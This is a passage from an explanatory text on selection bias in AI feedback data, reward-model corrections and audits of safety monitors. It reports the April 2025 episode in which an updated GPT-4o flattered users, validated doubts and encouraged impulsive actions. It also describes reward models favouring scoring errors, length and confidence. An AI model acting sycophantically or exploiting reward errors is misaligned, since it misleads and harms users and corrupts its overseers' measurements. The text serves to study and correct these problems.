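The studies seem to differ on whether personalisation helps users. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users became more alike without becoming better off, whereas higher ratings in the music app suggest that people were hearing more songs they liked. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one, and a recommender can fall short of the ideal and still be useful. The real users also differed in how generously they rated, which the simulation left out because it modelled choices, not ratings. In both cases, a developer would be wrong to treat the resulting data as a neutral record of people's preferences.

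### Thumbs under a chatbot's answers

Chatbots have a similar feedback loop if developers train on users' ratings. The current model writes the responses, some users rate them, and those ratings help shape the next model. As with recommender systems, users choose whether to rate, but exposure works differently because they bring their own questions and usually see one answer instead of choosing from a list.

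Little is known about which chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down, or when they do. OpenAI's published account of the episode described below gives no response rate and doesn't describe the users who respond. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) found that, among restaurant reviewers on Yelp, people who had posted fewer than five ratings gave mostly five stars, with a second peak at one star, while more frequent raters most often gave four. If chatbot users behave similarly, and most of them rarely click, ratings will come mainly from people who are unusually pleased or annoyed.

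That alone would not make a reward model favour the wrong responses, because a thumbs rating has only two values. The ranking of responses can change if the chance of a click also depends on the kind of response. Suppose a plain response and a flattering one each satisfy 70% of users. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 1% of the time after either response. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time after the plain response but 3% of the time after the flattering one, perhaps because praise makes them more generous.

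Thumbs-up then make up 70% of the clicks on plain responses and 87.5% of the clicks on flattering ones. The click is a collider because flattery and satisfaction both affect whether a user clicks. Satisfied users are as likely as dissatisfied users to rate a plain response, but three times as likely to rate a flattering one (selection ratios of 1 and 3). A reward model trained on these clicks would learn to prefer flattery, no matter how many clicks it had.

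Users may also like flattery. If 87.5% of users were satisfied with flattering responses and everyone clicked 1% of the time, the thumbs would show the same percentages. The number of clicks would help distinguish the two cases, since flattering responses would get 2.4 times as many clicks as plain ones in the first case and the same number in the second. But real click rates can vary for many other reasons.

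A better test would be to ask for ratings of randomly chosen responses, as the Yahoo researchers did with songs, although people could still ignore the request. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) describes an app in which users must like or dislike song clips that they can't search for or skip. A chatbot could similarly withhold its next answer until the user had rated the last one, but few people would accept that.

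### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

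Thumbs data were therefore one of several suspected contributors, and OpenAI called this an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct way to measure the signal's effect.

The account also doesn't show that selection was at fault. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with other people's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it, which suggests that real liking played a part, since users in such a test don't normally choose their model. However, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is still optional, and OpenAI used these ratings as one of its measures in these tests. It also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which would be more informative here, but did not publish separate results for them.

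Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the other results were good. The testers' job was to judge the model's behaviour, while most users were presumably judging whether they liked an answer, so the two groups could disagree even if every user had voted.

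OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had given an explanation that doesn't involve selection. It said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy praise today and next month regret a decision it encouraged. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from every user on every response would still miss that regret, so correcting for who clicks would not have solved this part of the problem.

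### Why paid annotation is different

Paid annotators normally don't choose what to rate. A developer assigns them preference pairs and expects an answer for each one, even if they have no strong feelings about it. The Coat workers rated 24 coats they had looked at while shopping and 16 random ones, and a typical annotation job is more like rating the random coats. Findings about volunteered ratings are therefore poor evidence that paid preference data have the same bias.

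Selection can still affect annotators' comparison data if they may skip pairs, or if the developer later discards ties and split votes. Votes on public sites such as Arena are more like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because visitors ask their own questions and decide whether to vote.

The feedback loop can also affect paid annotation. If annotators compare only responses from the latest model, the reward model learns little about the kinds of response that the latest model no longer produces. This is a coverage gap rather than collider bias, because the developer picks the pairs before anyone judges them. Including responses from older or different models would help fill the gap, but it would not recover the ratings missing from voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which are missing because some users saw a response and didn't rate it.

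## Detecting and correcting selection bias

A developer can look for selection bias as the Yahoo researchers did, by comparing filtered data with a random sample. For each feature a model might rely on, such as alarming words or length, the developer measures the correlation with the label in both sets. A large difference suggests that selection changed the correlation. If the correlations match, a model's reliance on the feature must have some other cause, such as confounding or annotators' tastes.

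### What a random audit costs

In the monitoring example, alarming words are unrelated to harm in the full traffic of 1,000,000 transcripts. Among the 44,330 flagged transcripts, the odds ratio between the two is 0.03. A random audit of 10,000 transcripts from all traffic would find about 100 harmful ones, about five of which would contain alarming words. The audit's estimate of the odds ratio would usually fall between 0.4 and 2.5, which is precise enough to reveal that the correlation in the flagged transcripts is false.

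Labelling unreviewed transcripts as harmless produced a milder error, with an odds ratio of 1.9. An audit would need about 40,000 transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

If reviewers have already read the flagged transcripts, auditing only the other 955,670 is more efficient. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain about 50 harmful ones, give or take 7. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 4,800 missed harmful transcripts, give or take 14%.

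If harm were a hundred times rarer, the monitor would miss only about 48 harmful transcripts. An audit of 10,000 unflagged transcripts would have a 61% chance of finding none of them, and that result would rule out only totals above about 290 missed transcripts. Reviewers would have to read about half of the unflagged traffic to estimate the number of misses to within 14%.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers mislabel one in 1,000 harmless transcripts as harmful, an audit of 10,000 produces about ten false cases. That is tolerable if the sample contains 50 real cases, but not if it contains an average of 0.5. Having a second person check every apparent miss would help and would take little work.

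A developer can find more misses for the same effort by sampling suspicious transcripts at a higher rate. Suppose a second model can pick out a group that makes up 5% of the unflagged transcripts but contains half of the 48 misses. Reading 5,000 transcripts from that group and 5,000 from the rest would find 2.6 misses on average instead of 0.5.

### Inverse-probability weighting

A sample that favours suspicious transcripts doesn't represent the traffic, but weighting can correct for this if the developer knows each transcript's chance of review. Each reviewed transcript then counts as one divided by that chance. In the main example, reviewers read every flagged transcript, so each has a weight of 1. An unflagged transcript has a chance of 10,000 in 955,670, so each one that reviewers read has a weight of about 95.6. On average, the counts are:

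| | Flagged (weight 1) | Audited (weight 95.6) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 475 | 0.26 | 500 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 29,700 | 207 | 49,500 |
| Harmful, without them | 4,750 | 49.7 | 9,500 |
| Harmless, without them | 9,405 | 9,743 | 940,500 |

The weighted totals match the full traffic, so 1% of transcripts are harmful whether or not they contain alarming words. For estimating recall, this weighting is equivalent to the Begg-Greenes correction. The estimated odds ratio would usually fall between about 0.8 and 1.3, a much narrower range than an audit of 10,000 transcripts drawn from all traffic would give. To train a classifier on these data, the developer multiplies each transcript's loss by its weight.

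Unequal weights make many other estimates less precise. For a quantity unrelated to flags or harm, the 54,330 reviewed transcripts give an estimate about as precise as 10,900 random ones would. Very small review probabilities make the problem worse, because a transcript that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of review counts as 10,000 transcripts. Developers can cap the weights, which makes estimates steadier but brings back some bias.

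Weighting also requires every item to have some chance of selection. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that if a selection rule ignores some items completely, the weighted estimate of a model's average loss is too low by exactly the amount those items would have contributed, as if the model made no errors on them. A monitor with a strict threshold causes this problem if people review only what it flags.

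Their remedy is to make the rule partly random. With a small probability the developer picks an item at random, and otherwise follows the rule. Because active learning picks items one at a time without putting them back, the weights need a slightly different formula. If a developer labels M items from a pool of N, and the m-th item had a chance q of being the next pick, its weight is:

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

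If items are chosen at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When a developer labels 100 items from a pool of 1,000, the first item gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random choice, and 1.9 if it was half as likely.

### When nobody recorded the chances

The probability that a case is selected for review is unknown when selection depends on user complaints or reviewers' hunches. A developer can estimate it from recorded characteristics, as van Alten and colleagues did for UK Biobank volunteers, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the records. In the simulated heart data, for example, weights helped only when they included the hidden clinical sign.

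*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions under which a reward model's predictions have a causal interpretation. One is that no unrecorded factor affects both which responses people compare and which they prefer. This condition can fail when users write their own prompts. For example, medical experts may ask questions that produce jargon-filled answers, and may also like such answers more than other people do.

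Weighting also requires every combination of relevant features to have some chance of appearing, because it can't correct for combinations that never appear. For example, complete answers are rarely succinct, so there may be too few answers with both features to separate their effects.

### Bounds on selection that cannot be modelled

A developer who can't estimate the chances of selection can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain a result. As shown earlier, the odds ratio in the selected data is the true odds ratio multiplied by the selection factor. Among the reviewed chats in the chemistry example, the odds ratio between asking about chemistry and harm was 6.6. Selection could explain all of it only if the selection ratio for chemistry questions were at least 6.6 times the ratio for lock questions. If the developer can rule out a selection factor above 3, the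 true odds ratio must be at least 2.2. In that example the factor was 6.6, so a developer who ruled out factors above 3 would have been wrong.

Smith and VanderWeele's limit on collider bias can be used to calculate how strong a hidden factor must be to explain a result. If there is no real effect, the factor needs risk ratios of about 2.2 with both selection and the outcome to create an apparent risk ratio of 2, assuming these risk ratios are all equal.

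Bounds that assume nothing about selection are usually too wide to be useful. If nobody reads any unflagged transcripts in the monitoring example, the share of harmful traffic could be anywhere from 0.5% to 96%. Assuming that unflagged transcripts are harmful no more often than flagged ones lowers the upper limit to 12%. A modest random audit can narrow the range more than a strong assumption like this one. If reviewers read 2,000 random unflagged transcripts and find ten harmful ones, the plausible range is 0.75% to 1.4%.

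### Weights in large neural networks

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights.

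Weighting examples to correct selection bias can have little effect if a network keeps training after it classifies every training example correctly. With the usual loss function, training can keep lowering the loss by making the network's scores more extreme. If m is an example's score in the correct direction, its loss shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so multiplying the loss by a weight w is equivalent to reducing m by log w. A weight of 256 is equivalent to a reduction of about 5.5, which matters when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach the hundreds. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses the effect formally.

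*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes the problem to this type of loss, not to the size of the network. If the loss instead shrinks as a power of the score, a weight acts like dividing the score by a constant, which still has an effect when scores are large. With weights, such a loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss.

Byrd and Lipton also found that penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. But a developer would then have to tune an unrelated setting to make the weights work.

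The problem may be less serious for reward models, which developers often train for only one pass through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the typical three or four passes of training. The problem would be more serious with longer training or larger models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which larger models responded less to weighting than smaller ones.

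Dropping examples until the remaining data have the right proportions did affect the networks' predictions, even after long training. But discarding data is a serious drawback when the useful examples are rare. To match the audit's sampling rate in the monitoring example, a developer would keep only about 1% of the flagged transcripts, which would reduce the number of harmful training examples from about 5,275 to about 105.

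Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting data to correct the bias from active learning helped linear regression but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks on little data. They think concentrating on informative examples can help a network generalise, and that the weights remove this benefit.

Collider bias can still matter despite their finding. Active learning need not cause it, but user reports can if they depend on harm that isn't evident from the text. In that case, training without weights leaves the error uncorrected. Weights also remain useful for measuring a network's performance, since a weighted average doesn't depend on how the network learned.

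### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Developers can also change the data directly by training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response, instead of dropping pairs with split votes. If two of three annotators chose A, the reward model's target is a 67% chance that A wins, which corresponds to a lead of 0.7 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. An even split corresponds to no lead. Training on soft labels is equivalent to training on every vote separately, except for how much each pair counts.

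In the earlier example with two accuracy annotators and one style annotator, soft labels would keep the pairs where accuracy and style conflict and accuracy wins, but they would not record who disagreed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that averaging can hide differences in people's preferences, so a model trained on the average may suit some groups poorly.

### Pairs that separate content from format

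*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds response pairs built from existing data. For each prompt, it takes both responses from each of two other prompts, which gives four off-topic responses. An on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, even if it lost its original comparison, and two off-topic responses tie. Each original pair therefore yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties.

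Suppose 80% of original winners contain bold text, compared with 20% of losers. Across the eight new pairs with a winner, the on-topic and off-topic responses both contain bold text 50% of the time, so bold text doesn't predict which response wins. Training on the ties teaches the reward model not to reward bold text, much like the constructed ties described earlier. Unlike a filter or a length penalty, this method doesn't require the developer to list the suspect features.

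With these pairs, a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that controls for length, up from 33.5% with the ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the added pairs remove the influence of format, but it is less convincing than their results. The original pairs stay in the data, and the winning responses in those pairs still contain more bold text. A flexible reward model could learn to ignore bold text in off-topic responses and still reward it in on-topic ones.

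### Filtering out formatted responses

Deleting every response that contains a suspect feature is simpler. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tried this with bold text and lists. For each format, they tested reward models on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in that format. After filtering, the bold version still scored higher in 57.5% of pairs, and the list version in 51%. They call the preference for bold text significant, but with 200 pairs, even an unbiased model could reach 57% by chance.

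In another comparison, filtering almost eliminated the measured preferences for bold text and lists. The bold version's win rate fell from 89% to 49%, and the list version's from 92.5% to 52.5%. But filtering also removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in each of RewardBench's four categories. A reward model with two outputs, one trained to track formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, reduced the preferences about as much and kept accuracy close to or above the original level.

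The filter selects on the text alone, so it shouldn't create collider bias, but it leaves the reward model with no evidence about how much formatting matters. Very little data can then determine how the model scores formatting. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs in which bold text always won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, the bold version's win rate rose to 88%. Even without those pairs, a language model trained with the filtered reward model used more bold text and lists than it had before training.

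Filters that use a model's own scores can remove the examples that would correct it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) studies photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. A network learns the backgrounds first, so landbirds over water are difficult for it to classify, whatever the birds look like. A developer who drops difficult examples as probable errors would therefore drop many that show the background doesn't matter.

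An alternative method for selecting training images scores the difficulty of the bird and the background separately. Training on the 10% of images it selected raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 11%.

### How best-of-N selection favours scoring errors

A reward model also selects data after its own training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring responses, but more gradually.

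Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent scoring error. Either can produce a high score, so being chosen is a collider (quality → chosen ← error). A chosen response with mediocre quality probably had a large error in its favour. If quality and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, their correlation is zero among all responses but about −0.66 among responses chosen as the highest-scoring of 64.

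The average winner is about 1.7 points better than the average response, but its score is 3.3 points higher, so half of its apparent advantage is error. If the variance of the error were three times that of quality, error would account for three quarters of the advantage. When the reward model overvalues length, part of this error comes from length, and the winners tend to be too long.

### When a correction moves the bias

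Developers often try to fix this by removing the link between length and reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests two such corrections on five reward models under best-of-64 selection. One correction fits a curve of score against length across all responses, then subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037.

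Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, however. The correlations between length and score within prompts were:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench 2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
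| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, the link became stronger in three of the four newer models, but all four now favoured shorter responses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the link became stronger in all four models, and they now favoured longer responses.

Differences between prompts could explain this. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words among answers to the same question, but questions that need long answers also get higher scores. Across all answers, the score might then rise by three points per 100 words. Subtracting three points per 100 words would remove the overall correlation but penalise length by two points per 100 words within each question. If hard maths problems get long answers and low scores, the correction would instead leave longer answers with scores that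 are too high.

The other correction compares long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes the difference from the reward model's internal signals. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in all five models on AlpacaEval, as expected if differences between prompts caused the problem.

Subtracting the curve had mostly small practical effects. Responses selected after the subtraction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those the uncorrected models selected. On GSM8K, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The within-prompt correction did better on AlpacaEval for four of the five models, but for the fifth, the responses selected with it won only 46.2% of comparisons.

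A correction can also shift the bias to another feature, which the researchers call bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four runs for each:

| Penalty | Average length (tokens) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
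| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The strongest penalty made the model terser, more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

It is less certain that the model became overconfident because the reward model favoured confidence. Other research has found that reward models often favour confidence, but the researchers did not measure this in their trained models. Pressure to be brief might also have reduced accuracy directly. The experiment used only one language model and one reward model. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%.

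Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift in a reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases. The bold version's win rate fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the list version's rose from 68.5% to 84%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always show whether a correction will help. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a correction removes length. In the simple case the paper analyses, this changes the trained model's average quality by −c/β, where c is the covariance between length and quality in the starting model's own responses and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. The correction therefore lowers quality if the starting model's longer responses tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The fixed test set can be identical in both cases.

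The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N selection or a short period of training, starting from at least two different language models. Developers should measure quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. These tests can detect a shift only to features that the developer measures.
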